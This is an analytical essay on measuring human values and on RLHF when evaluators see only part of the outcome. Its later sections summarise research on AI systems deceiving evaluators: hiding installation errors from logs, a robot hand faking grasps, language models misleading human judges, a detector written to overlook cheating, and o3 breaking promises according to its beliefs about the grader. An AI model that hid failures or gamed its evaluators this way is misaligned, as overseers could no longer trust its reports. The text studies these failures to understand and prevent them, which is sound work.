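Weak complementarity is plausible for a boating pond, but pure existence value violates it by definition. If the angler would pay another $50 a year to keep the lake clean even after moving away for good, the true value is $250. She would make the same trips with or without this extra value, so the economist would still estimate $200 and could not tell from her trips whether weak complementarity holds. For someone who never visits the lake, the method gives zero, however much that person values keeping it clean.

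### What donations and votes reveal

People's behaviour sometimes reveals existence value. If a charity works in the distant city, the woman can change the strangers' lives by giving to it, and her gifts are evidence of how much she cares. Suppose she believes that a $50 gift will raise the probability of some good outcome by *p*, and the outcome is worth *V* dollars to her. If she cares only about the outcome, she will give when *pV* is more than 50. Her gift shows that *V* is above $500 if she thinks *p* is 10%, and above $5,000 if she thinks it is 1%. An observer learns only about *pV*, the value of the outcome weighted by the effect she believes her gift has.

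Even the product may be misleading. She might give because she enjoys giving or wants to be thanked, or hold back because she expects others to pay.

Voting on a tax is more informative. Suppose a ballot measure would cost her household a tax of *T* and would, she thinks, achieve its aim with probability *e*. If *q* is the chance that her vote decides the result, then the expected gain from voting yes instead of no is

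*q*(*eV* − *T*).

Her chance of casting the deciding vote is tiny, but it multiplies both the tax and the benefit. It may affect whether she votes, but which way she votes depends only on whether *eV* is greater than *T*. She also can't leave others to pay the tax, because everyone pays if the measure passes. Her vote still reflects both her values and her belief about whether the measure will work.

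### Asking the public about two oil spills

Real ballots seldom include a price for a single lake or species, so economists use hypothetical ones. In a *contingent valuation* survey, researchers offer people something that no market sells, usually by asking them to vote on a plan that would cost them a stated amount. In effect, the researchers invent an action that would change *y*.

The method became famous after the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. One estimate put the direct loss from cancelled recreation there at about $4 million. Most Americans would never see the Sound, and their loss would leave what economists call "no behavioral trace". The State of Alaska paid a team of economists and survey researchers to measure that loss. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues,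 2003) describes their work.

Interviewers visited 1,043 people at home in a national sample, with a response rate of 75%. They spent almost half of a 40-minute interview explaining the spill and the plan. They said the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no species with extinction, and that bird numbers would recover within three to five years. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for the next ten years and prevent another such spill. Each household would pay a one-time federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, assigned at random. When in doubt, the team chose the option likely to give a lower figure. They showed no photographs of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a vote against.

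Support fell from 67% at $10 to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Using these votes and a follow-up question at a second price, the team estimated that the median household would pay $30, or $2.8 billion for the country. The mean was higher, at least $54 and as much as $97 under one statistical model, because some people would pay much more. A second national survey two years later gave almost identical results. Exxon paid $1 billion to settle the governments' lawsuits, on top of the more than $2 billion it had spent on the response and restoration.

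The votes also depended on belief, as the formula predicts. About a third of respondents doubted that the escort ships would prevent all or nearly all of the damage, and they were willing to pay less. Carson and colleagues calculated that the median would have been $42 if everyone had thought the plan completely effective. Another 18% protested that Exxon or the oil companies should pay, and they too offered less, though this reflects their sense of fairness rather than how much they care for seabirds.

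After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, the US government commissioned a larger survey. Interviewers spoke to 3,656 people between October 2013 and July 2014, with a response rate of 48%. Respondents voted on a programme to prevent a similar spill. Half heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, and the other half also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

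| One-time tax | Voted for, shorter list of harms | Voted for, longer list of harms |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52% | 58% |
| $65 | 44% | 49% |
| $135 | 36% | 38% |
| $265 | 28% | 35% |
| $435 | 24% | 28% |

Support fell as the tax rose, and it was higher for the longer list at every price. The researchers estimated that the average household would pay at least $136 for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one. Across 112.6 million households, the second figure comes to $17.2 billion. This total includes the Gulf's value to people who fish or take holidays there as well as its existence value. BP's 2016 settlement included $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources.

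### Do the answers measure value?

Exxon also hired economists. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, which it funded, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked 1,205 shoppers in two malls near Atlanta about waterfowl that died after landing in ponds of waste oil. The shoppers wrote down the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices, to have the ponds covered with wire nets that would save the birds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the differences were not statistically significant.

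If the shoppers were reporting what birds are worth to them, the first 2,000 birds were worth about as much as all 200,000. They seem more likely to have been expressing a general wish to help wildlife, or paying for the satisfaction of doing good. Desvousges had expected the surveys to pass this test easily.

In *Contingent Valuation*, Diamond and Hausman (1994) asked for a stricter test. People may reasonably pay less than double for two lakes, since the second may be worth less to them than the first. The test therefore asks one group what it would pay to clean lake A, another what it would pay to clean lake B once A is clean, and a third what it would pay to clean both. The first two amounts should add up to the third, apart from the small effect of having already spent some money. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed such an *adding-up test*, and concluded that contingent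 valuation was unfit for assessing damages or for weighing costs and benefits.

Meanwhile, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that writes rules for assessing oil-spill damage, had asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the method. The panel, which knew about the bird experiment, concluded in 1993 that surveys could be reliable enough for courts to use as a starting point if researchers followed strict guidelines. The guidelines favoured in-person interviews and a vote on a stated price, and required evidence that answers respond to the scale of the harm. The Alaskan survey had already met most of them, and the Gulf survey was designed to test whether answers responded to scale.

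Defenders of the method criticised the bird experiment on several grounds. The shoppers filled in the questionnaire in about ten minutes, without an interviewer. The questionnaire also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the bird population, which makes the three numbers sound alike. And each shopper saw only one of the numbers. Kevin Boyle, a member of the original team, wrote in the 2010 edition that this is harder than choosing in a shop, where a customer can compare the alternatives on the shelf.

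But the design of the bird questionnaire can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment with 1,607 shoppers, Desvousges and colleagues found that people would pay no more to limit the damage from all oil spills than from small ones alone. This was true whether shoppers named their own figure or answered yes or no to a stated price. The two formats also gave very different results. When asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those who named their own figure wrote down $1,000 or more.

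The Gulf survey did better, but willingness to pay was only an eighth higher for the larger set of harms, and nobody knows how much higher it should have been. A test of scale can therefore detect answers that don't change with scale, but not whether the others change by the right amount.

When researchers can sell a good, they can compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay. Boyle cites a review of 28 such comparisons in which the median overstatement was 35%. That error is tolerable for many purposes, but it may not be the same for things that nobody has ever bought.

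The argument has not ended. An OECD review reports that Hausman returned to it in 2012, complaining that respondents "invent their answers on the fly", and that several economists published replies. *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025) recounts how others argued about adding-up tests in 2016 and again in 2020.

Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, economists who use the method, published the most recent assessment, *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (2025). They reanalysed 120 data sets from 51 articles in which people said yes or no to a single price. In 22% of the comparisons between prices, support was higher at the higher price, which may often be due to small samples. On average, 23% of people still said yes at the top of the price range, so the data revealed little about how much they would really pay. Six ways of calculating the average amount people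 would pay all gave between $18 and $21 with tidy textbook data, but their results could differ greatly with real data.

These surveys are much better evidence that people value distant things than of how much they value them. In both oil-spill surveys, support fell as the price rose, and large minorities voted to pay more than $100 to protect places that many of them would never visit. That is enough to reject the assumption that g is zero, which a system looking only at everyday behaviour might make, but not enough to put a dollar value on a murre. The votes also don't show whether people were paying for the birds or for peace of mind. US regulations blur the two by defining existence value by what people are "willing to pay to know that the resource would continue to exist".

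### Predicting values from other values

No survey could cover everything a powerful system might affect. De Font-Reaulx uses the term *value generalization problem* for the task of predicting the rest of a person's values from the few they have shown, and proposes to solve it by working out why people value what they do.

De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is sure that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. One can infer this without having seen the cousin avoid scorpions, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and knows that scorpions sting. People make such predictions about one another all the time, which is hard to explain if human values are just a long list of unrelated items.

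The proposal is to treat most values as *instrumental*, meaning that people want one thing because they expect it to bring about another. In a simplified version, the value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ [P(*xᵢ* | *o*) − P(*xᵢ* | not *o*)] × [V(*xᵢ*) − V(not *xᵢ*)].

Here r(*o*) is the value of *o* for its own sake, the *xᵢ* are the outcomes it affects, and the probabilities are the person's beliefs about what *o* would cause. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.12 × 100 = 12 to her as protection against flu, even if she has never considered how much she values it. If she believed she was already immune, that protection would be worth nothing to her.

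An ordinary utility function records that Miriam likes being vaccinated and likes being free of flu, but not that she likes the first because of the second. A learner using inverse reinforcement learning might see her get the injection and conclude that she finds injections rewarding. De Font-Reaulx wants learners to represent people's reasons as well, so that they can apply those reasons to new cases. Nobody has shown by their behaviour how they feel about a catastrophe that has never happened, but it is easy to infer that they would want to avoid it, because it would destroy so much else they care about.

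The argument is persuasive for scorpions and catastrophes. But de Font-Reaulx only proposes how to build such a learner and does not test one. The learner would need information on people's beliefs about causes, which are hard to infer from behaviour. It would also inherit any errors in those beliefs. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they wrongly think it harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke.

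The method also has to start from a correct list of things that people value for their own sake, which is a problem for existence value. If someone wants tigers to survive but expects no benefit from them, that value lies entirely in r(*o*). No causal chain leads to it from health or comfort, so a learner could not derive it from them.

A learner could try to generalise from the behaviour it observes. Suppose a woman helps every injured person she comes across. She may value everyone's welfare, or only the welfare of people she comes across, and both accounts fit everything she has done. Most of us would assume the first, because we know other people and assume she is like them. A learner would have to make the same assumption, or ask her.

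## What do AI systems learn from people who see only part of the outcome?

Asking people about an outcome can reveal values that their actions never would, because the question can be about strangers they cannot help. But people can answer only from what they see. *The Pointers Problem* begins with an AI system that tries to find out what Wentworth wants by showing pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One of these worlds contains a genocide in an obscure country. Nobody can examine a whole world, so Wentworth looks through the pictures, doesn't notice the killing, and ranks this world about as high as a similar one without it. If a few pictures include mass graves, probably in shots of news broadcasts, Wentworth ranks that world low. The system may then conclude that people prefer genocides that are not reported in the news.

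Wentworth answered honestly throughout, but the rankings followed estimated utility, which a system can raise either by preventing massacres or by keeping them out of the pictures. Having people rank the system's possible actions instead would not be enough, because they would have to foresee everything each action would lead to. Someone from the Middle Ages, for example, could hardly judge a plan that involved genetic engineering.

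### Judging by appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built this problem into a model of RLHF. The AI system sees the whole state, but the *evaluator*, the person who compares its behaviour, does not. Feedback arises in four steps:

1. The system acts, which produces a course of events *s*.
2. The evaluator receives an observation of it, O(*s*), such as a report.
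3. The evaluator forms a belief, B(*s*′ | O(*s*)), which gives a probability to each course of events *s*′ that might lie behind the observation.
4. The evaluator works out the average return under that belief and compares it with the average for another observation.

If G is the return that the evaluator would assign after seeing everything, the average in step 4 is

G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s*′ | O(*s*)) G(*s*′).

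The evaluator chooses between observations in the Boltzmann-rational way, according to the difference in G_obs.

Standard RLHF leaves out the evaluator's belief and treats a choice between two reports as a choice between the events behind them. Lang and colleagues show that if each course of events always produces the same observation, a learner given unlimited comparisons will infer G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. Training then optimises the policy for the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, although the evaluator wants the highest average G, written J. The same happens with methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train a system on comparisons without a separate reward model.

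One week, the AI system that arranges care for the father living abroad reports no problems to his daughter. She thinks there is a 90% chance that he is well, which is worth 10 to her, and a 10% chance that he is ill and alone, which is worth 0, so the week is worth 9 to her on average. A report that he was ill and a nurse looked after him is worth only 4. With β = 1, she will prefer the report of no problems more than 99% of the time. If he was ill and alone, the system still gets a score of 9, although the week was worth 0.

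The daughter's 90% confidence in a report of no problems is reasonable while most such reports are true. But training favours that report in bad weeks as well as good ones, so the system will learn to send it more often in bad weeks, and her 90% will be too high. Lang and colleagues prove that this problem would disappear if evaluators knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. A daughter who knew that the system reported no problems every week would learn nothing from the report, and her estimates would be right on average. In practice, evaluators don't know the policy, especially while training is still changing it.

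### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues use two quantities to measure how misleading appearances are. The *overestimation error* of a course of events is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it does not. A policy π's errors, E⁺(π) and E⁻(π), are the averages of these quantities over everything that might happen under π.

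They use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to a reference policy, usually the truly best one.

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better to the evaluator (a higher J_obs).
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but is truly worse (a lower J).

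Overjustification can do harm even though it makes the evaluator's estimates more accurate. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with a supervisor. The student could explain the past week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest of the time to discuss what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour proving how hard they worked, the supervisor is better informed but the student gets less out of the meeting.

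Their main theorem concerns a policy that is optimal for appearances but not in truth. If each course of events always produces the same observation, and the truly best policy is not also the best-looking one, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. At least one of the two errors is zero for any course of events, so overestimation minus underestimation always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy gives

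E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must have gone up or underestimation must have gone down. A rise in overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because the policy also looks better, and a fall in underestimation counts as overjustification because the policy is also worse.

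*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. If the best policy is truly worth 8 and training selects one truly worth 5, the evaluator must overrate the selected policy relative to the best one by at least 3.

The theorem mainly classifies the ways training on appearances can go wrong, and doesn't show how often it will do so or by how much. It applies even when the system has no intention to deceive. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a system begins some tasks in a bad state through no fault of its own, and training still leads it to choose worse actions because they conceal the bad luck.

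### When does it pay to hide an error?

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI system has to install a graphics card's drivers, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. The evaluator sees only a log of messages. The system can add a few characters to the installation command to discard any error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

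Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt at CUDA costs 5, and hiding the failure costs a further *r*, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. If the log mentions only the drivers, the system may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure. Let *h* be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. To the evaluator, this silent log is worth

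(1 − *h*) × 1 + *h* × (1 − 5 − *r*) = 1 − *h*(5 + *r*).

A log with a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the system was ready to discard errors, so hiding errors pays whenever a silent log looks better than a visible failure. That is the case when

*h* < 5 / (5 + *r*).

With *r* = 1, the threshold is 83%. An evaluator who thinks 80% of silent logs conceal a failure will still train the system to conceal failures, because they rate a probable failure above a certain one. If the evaluator minded concealment much more, with *r* = 20, the threshold would fall to 20%.

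The table shows the case in which CUDA installs successfully half the time, *h* is 50% and *r* is 1.

| Policy | True value (J) | How it looks (J_obs) | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF selects the one that hides them, which is deceptive inflation.

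A more suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite fault. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten and the evaluator thinks 90% of silent logs conceal a failure. The system should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but the evaluator sees a silent log and values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. The evaluator values trying it with errors hidden at −2.9. RLHF therefore trains the system to make an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding one, which is called overjustification.

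No level of suspicion about hidden errors would have led to the right policy. The system should stop after installing the drivers whenever the chance of success is below one in three, but trying to install CUDA with errors hidden always looks better, because a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one earns an extra 10.

An evaluator who trusts the system can cause failures as bad as one who suspects it. In a companion example, the system has to install a package. A successful installation produces no message unless the system asks for a long log, which the evaluator finds tiresome. If the evaluator assumes that silence means success, the system learns to skip the installation. If the evaluator assumes that silence means the system did nothing, it learns to produce the log. With the values Lang and colleagues use, it never learns to install the package without the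 log, which is what the evaluator wants.

Lang and colleagues tested these predictions by running RLHF with a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, the system switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted. In the companion example, the results matched the theory in all but four of the settings they tried. These tests confirm the algebra, but they involved no real people.

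Evaluators cannot always compensate by changing how they rate. Lang and colleagues describe an abstract case in which no way of rating would work, and a garage robot could face the same situation. Suppose the robot can repair faulty brakes, disguise the fault, or leave the brakes alone. A repair usually succeeds and then looks the same as a disguised fault, but sometimes it visibly fails. If the evaluator gives brakes that look sound a higher score than brakes that look faulty, disguising the fault earns the highest average score, because a disguise never visibly fails. If the evaluator gives them a lower score, leaving the brakes alone earns the highest. No way of scoring appearances makes the robot prefer the real repair.

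Two simplifications in the model probably make RLHF look safer than it is. First, evaluators in the model can average over everything that might have happened, whereas real people form beliefs about a few features of a situation at most. Second, the system can affect what evaluators see only by changing the state. The model therefore does not cover a system that manages someone's savings and simply tells them that the savings are growing.

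### Misled evaluators in practice

In the best-known early case, from 2017, researchers at OpenAI used people's judgements of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained models with RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each and the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each,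 and could run them on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for being right and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model fitted to general ratings of chatbots. For programming, they had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

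| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the model's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row of the table, evaluators did worse than chance on the trained model's outputs. They spent at least as long on these outputs as on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When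 the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model misled people far less often.

A year later, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reported serious faults in the original study's code. The training code cut each story to about a tenth of its usual length, and the paper estimates that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model never received the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The training code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

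Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three setups, which used general chatbot ratings. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model.

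The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because no competent company would train a model to answer questions about stories it hadn't read. But it weakens Lang and colleagues' theory less. A reward model without the story is an extreme case of an evaluator who sees only part of the outcome, and the model trained this way misled real people, becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their own users' ratings.

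More recent models have been studied as agents that carry out tasks and then report on them. Li and colleagues trained small models, with four to eight billion parameters, to play roles, search for answers and shop on a simulated website. The models developed several kinds of deception when the reward depended mainly on the final outcome. Li and colleagues also describe a 2025 case from MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a language model had to build a detector for cheating by other models. It wrote one that looked credible but was designed to overlook subtle cheating. Someone who judged the detector only by reading it might well have approved it.

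*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one run of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained some copies of each version to believe that their grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and trained other copies to believe the reverse. They counted how often the models broke an explicit promise. Copies of the early version did so 40% of the time if they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they believed it rewarded honesty. The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader, and its rate fell to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a task where the models could falsify a log.

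The experiment suggests that reinforcement learning made o3's honesty depend more on its beliefs about what the grader would reward. Such a model would be less likely to report a failed installation if it predicts that the grader will never find out. The experiment did not test whether a grader's limited view had made o3 dishonest, because the researchers supplied the beliefs themselves.

### When the learner lacks facts about the evaluator

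An evaluator may also know things that the learner does not. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the evaluator's identity, the date, or the instructions the evaluator was following. When a company pools feedback from many people, the reward model has to combine their preferences into a single score for each output.

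Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to American universities. Most of its users are well off, so most prefer other advice to information about the Pell Grant, which is government aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% are well off and that students value the possible replies as follows.

| Reply | Well-off students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
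|---|---|---|---|
| Tips on writing an essay | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Information about the grant | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Any other reply | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Information about the grant has the highest average value, but if students always choose the reply they prefer, they will choose essay tips over it 80% of the time. Their choices show how many students prefer each reply, but not how much it matters to them. If the students were Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, their choices would slightly reflect how strongly they feel, because the well-off students would often choose the grant by mistake. Even then, students would choose the tips 58% of the time.

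Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, an old voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. Adding bad options can change this ranking even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose the company also includes two bad replies in the comparisons. Essay tips still win 80% of the time against each rival. Information about the grant wins 20% of the time against the tips and always beats the two bad replies, for an average of 73%, so the tips come first. If the company includes four bad replies instead of two, the grant's average rises to 84% and it comes first.

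The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the well-off students said they preferred every other reply to the one about the grant, that reply's average would fall to 20%. They might do this if they realised the chatbot would otherwise keep telling them about aid they could not get.

If students gave each reply a numerical score and the company fitted a model to the scores by least squares, the model would learn the average value and rank the grant first. That would work only if students used the scale the same way, but one student's 10 may mean no more than another's 2.

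Siththaranjan and colleagues propose instead that the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each output. A wide range can be a sign that people disagree for a reason missing from the data. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which instructions each rater had followed. The method detected the conflict. When the researchers penalised replies with a wide range of scores, the reward model was much less likely to favour harmful replies to users trying to get round a chatbot's safeguards. However, the method cannot identify what is missing. In the chatbot example, the company could not tell from a wide range of scores for the grant that family income was the reason, and a penalty for disagreement would make the chatbot mention the grant even less.

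### When the rater changes

Hidden context can vary within one person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who rate AI outputs for a living may judge differently under strain. They write the probability that a rater prefers one reply to another as *p*ₛ, where *s* now stands for the rater's condition, such as mood and attention. The reward model receives only the average of *p*ₛ over all the raters' conditions.

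If conditions such as exhaustion vary independently between raters and shift judgements equally in both directions, they act as noise, and more ratings reduce their effect. But suppose that rested raters choose a soothing reply over an accurate one 40% of the time, and exhausted raters do so 70% of the time. If half the ratings come from exhausted people, raters will choose the soothing reply 55% of the time overall. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would estimate that 55% more precisely but would not move it closer to 40%. Companies often check rating quality by measuring how much raters agree, but this would not reveal the problem if the raters were all exhausted at the same time.

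Raters' beliefs can have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people are more likely to prefer replies that match a user's stated views. If those views are false, a reward model that doesn't account for this will learn to favour agreement over accuracy.

The evidence for sycophancy is much stronger than the evidence that strain affects ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer the effect of strain as a hypothesis and plan how to test it, but they report no measured effect. Most of what researchers know about strain in this kind of work comes from people who screen violent or abusive material, not from people who compare chatbot replies. A company could test the idea directly by giving the same raters the same pairs of replies at the start and end of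 a long shift.

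## Can feedback be corrected by modelling what the evaluator believed?

People rewarded a simulated robot hand for hovering in front of an object because they wanted it to grasp the object and thought it had. A learning algorithm that modelled this mistaken belief could still infer from their approval that they value grasping, rather than hovering.

The same correction might help the daughter whose father lives abroad. She values a report of no problems at 9. A learner that knew her belief would treat the 9 as 90% of the value she places on his being well plus 10% of the value she places on his being ill and alone. That is one equation with two unknowns, so what the learner can work out depends on what else she rates.

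### What stays ambiguous when the beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues ask how much a learner could infer if it knew exactly what the evaluator believed after every observation. They write her beliefs as a matrix, B, in which each row gives the probabilities she assigns to the possible courses of events after one observation. If G lists the true return of each course of events, BG lists the average return she expects given each observation. Her choices depend on G only through BG, so even unlimited comparisons reveal BG, up to a constant, and nothing more about G.

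Suppose a customer collects her car from the garage robot and the brakes look sound. She thinks the robot is equally likely to have repaired them or disguised the fault. If she values a repair at 4 and a disguise at 0, brakes that look sound are worth 2 to her on average. They would also be worth 2 if she valued a repair at 0 and a disguise at 4, so both sets of values produce the same feedback. A learner with a perfect model of her beliefs could still choose the wrong set and train the robot to disguise faults.

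The two sets of values, (4, 0) and (0, 4), differ by (−4, 4). Weighting this difference by her beliefs gives ½ × (−4) + ½ × 4 = 0. The *kernel* of a matrix B, written ker B, is the set of all vectors that the matrix turns into zero in this way.

Some differences in the kernel are impossible, because a return is a sum of rewards for single states, and a state has the same reward wherever it occurs. Let Γ be the rule that turns a reward function into returns. Its *image*, im Γ, is the set of all returns that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits all the evaluator's choices exactly when

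G̃ = G + G′ + *c*, where G′ belongs to ker B ∩ im Γ

and *c* is a constant. The ambiguity is therefore ker B ∩ im Γ, the set of differences that some reward function could produce and that the evaluator's beliefs cancel out. If it contains only zero, her choices determine the best policy. Otherwise, unlike potential shaping, the ambiguity can leave the best policy in doubt even in the environment where the system learned.

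In the installation example where silence can mean success, the structure of returns removes the ambiguity completely. The system installs the programming language Python and can then try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. Suppose the evaluator sees a log that mentions only Python, thinks there is a 90% chance that the system also installed NumPy, and values this log at 5.5 more than doing nothing. Two other logs leave her in no doubt:

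- The system tries to install NumPy without Python and visibly fails, which is worth −1.
- It installs Python, tries to install NumPy and visibly fails, which is worth 0.

The difference between these values shows that Python alone is worth 1. If *x* is the value of installing both, then 0.9*x* + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so the learner can work out that *x* is 6 even though the evaluator never saw for certain that both were installed.

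This does not work in the CUDA example, because the evaluator cannot tell from any log whether a system that installed CUDA successfully was ready to hide errors. The true value of success is 11 in both cases. But if the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback would be the same if success were worth 111 when the system was ready to hide errors and −89 when it was not. A learner that settled on those values would make the system hide errors.

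Noisy observations can do less damage than missing ones. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator's choices determine the return function if random errors in what she sees don't erase the differences between courses of events, and she reasons correctly about those errors. The learner doesn't need to know what she saw on each occasion.

### Trying the correction on the installation tasks

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated evaluator. They gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs, along with exact choice probabilities for every pair of courses of events. The learner fitted a reward to each state, and they then computed the best policy for those rewards.

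| Task and evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF | Beliefs modelled | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works half the time; she thinks 50% of silent logs hide a failure | Tries, hides errors | Tries, hides errors | Tries, logs errors |
| CUDA works one time in ten; she thinks 90% of silent logs hide a failure | Tries, logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy works half the time; she thinks 90% of silent logs mean success | Stops | Installs without the long log | Installs without the long log |
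| NumPy works half the time; she thinks 10% of silent logs mean success | Installs with the long log | Installs without the long log | Installs without the long log |

Modelling beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF did so in none. The method failed in the first case because of the ambiguity between a successful installation with errors visible and one with errors hidden. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the method's success there to luck. So only the two NumPy cases show the method working for the reason the theory gives.

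In the second case, the corrected system stops after installing the drivers, even though the suspicious evaluator rates the resulting log badly. A company using this method would sometimes have to release a system whose behaviour its evaluators disliked, because the company trusted its model of their beliefs more than their ratings. If that model were wrong, the bad ratings would no longer serve as a warning.

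The correction can also make things worse. Lang and colleagues construct an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than training to look good to the evaluator does. They suggest looking for learning methods that favour safe return functions, or that act cautiously when several return functions fit the feedback, but do not develop one.

### How accurate must the belief model be?

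No learner would know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief matrix lead to only small errors in the inferred returns. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most a small amount ρ, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q,

where the bars measure the size of a list of numbers and Q is a factor that depends on the true beliefs. The loss from following the resulting policy is limited too.

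The factor Q can be large. In the NumPy example, if the learner thinks the evaluator's belief is 92% when it is really 90%, it will value installing both packages at 5.89 instead of 6. If her belief is really 10%, she values the silent log at 1.5, and a learner that thinks her belief is 12% will value installing both packages at 5.17. The same two-point mistake produces an error more than seven times as large, because her rating of a silent log depends little on how much she values success when she thinks success is unlikely.

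A more basic problem is that B needs a column for every possible course of events, and nobody holds beliefs in that form. A customer at a garage wonders whether the brakes are safe, but does not assign probabilities to every sequence of movements the robot might have made. Beliefs also vary from one evaluator to another.

### Beliefs about features

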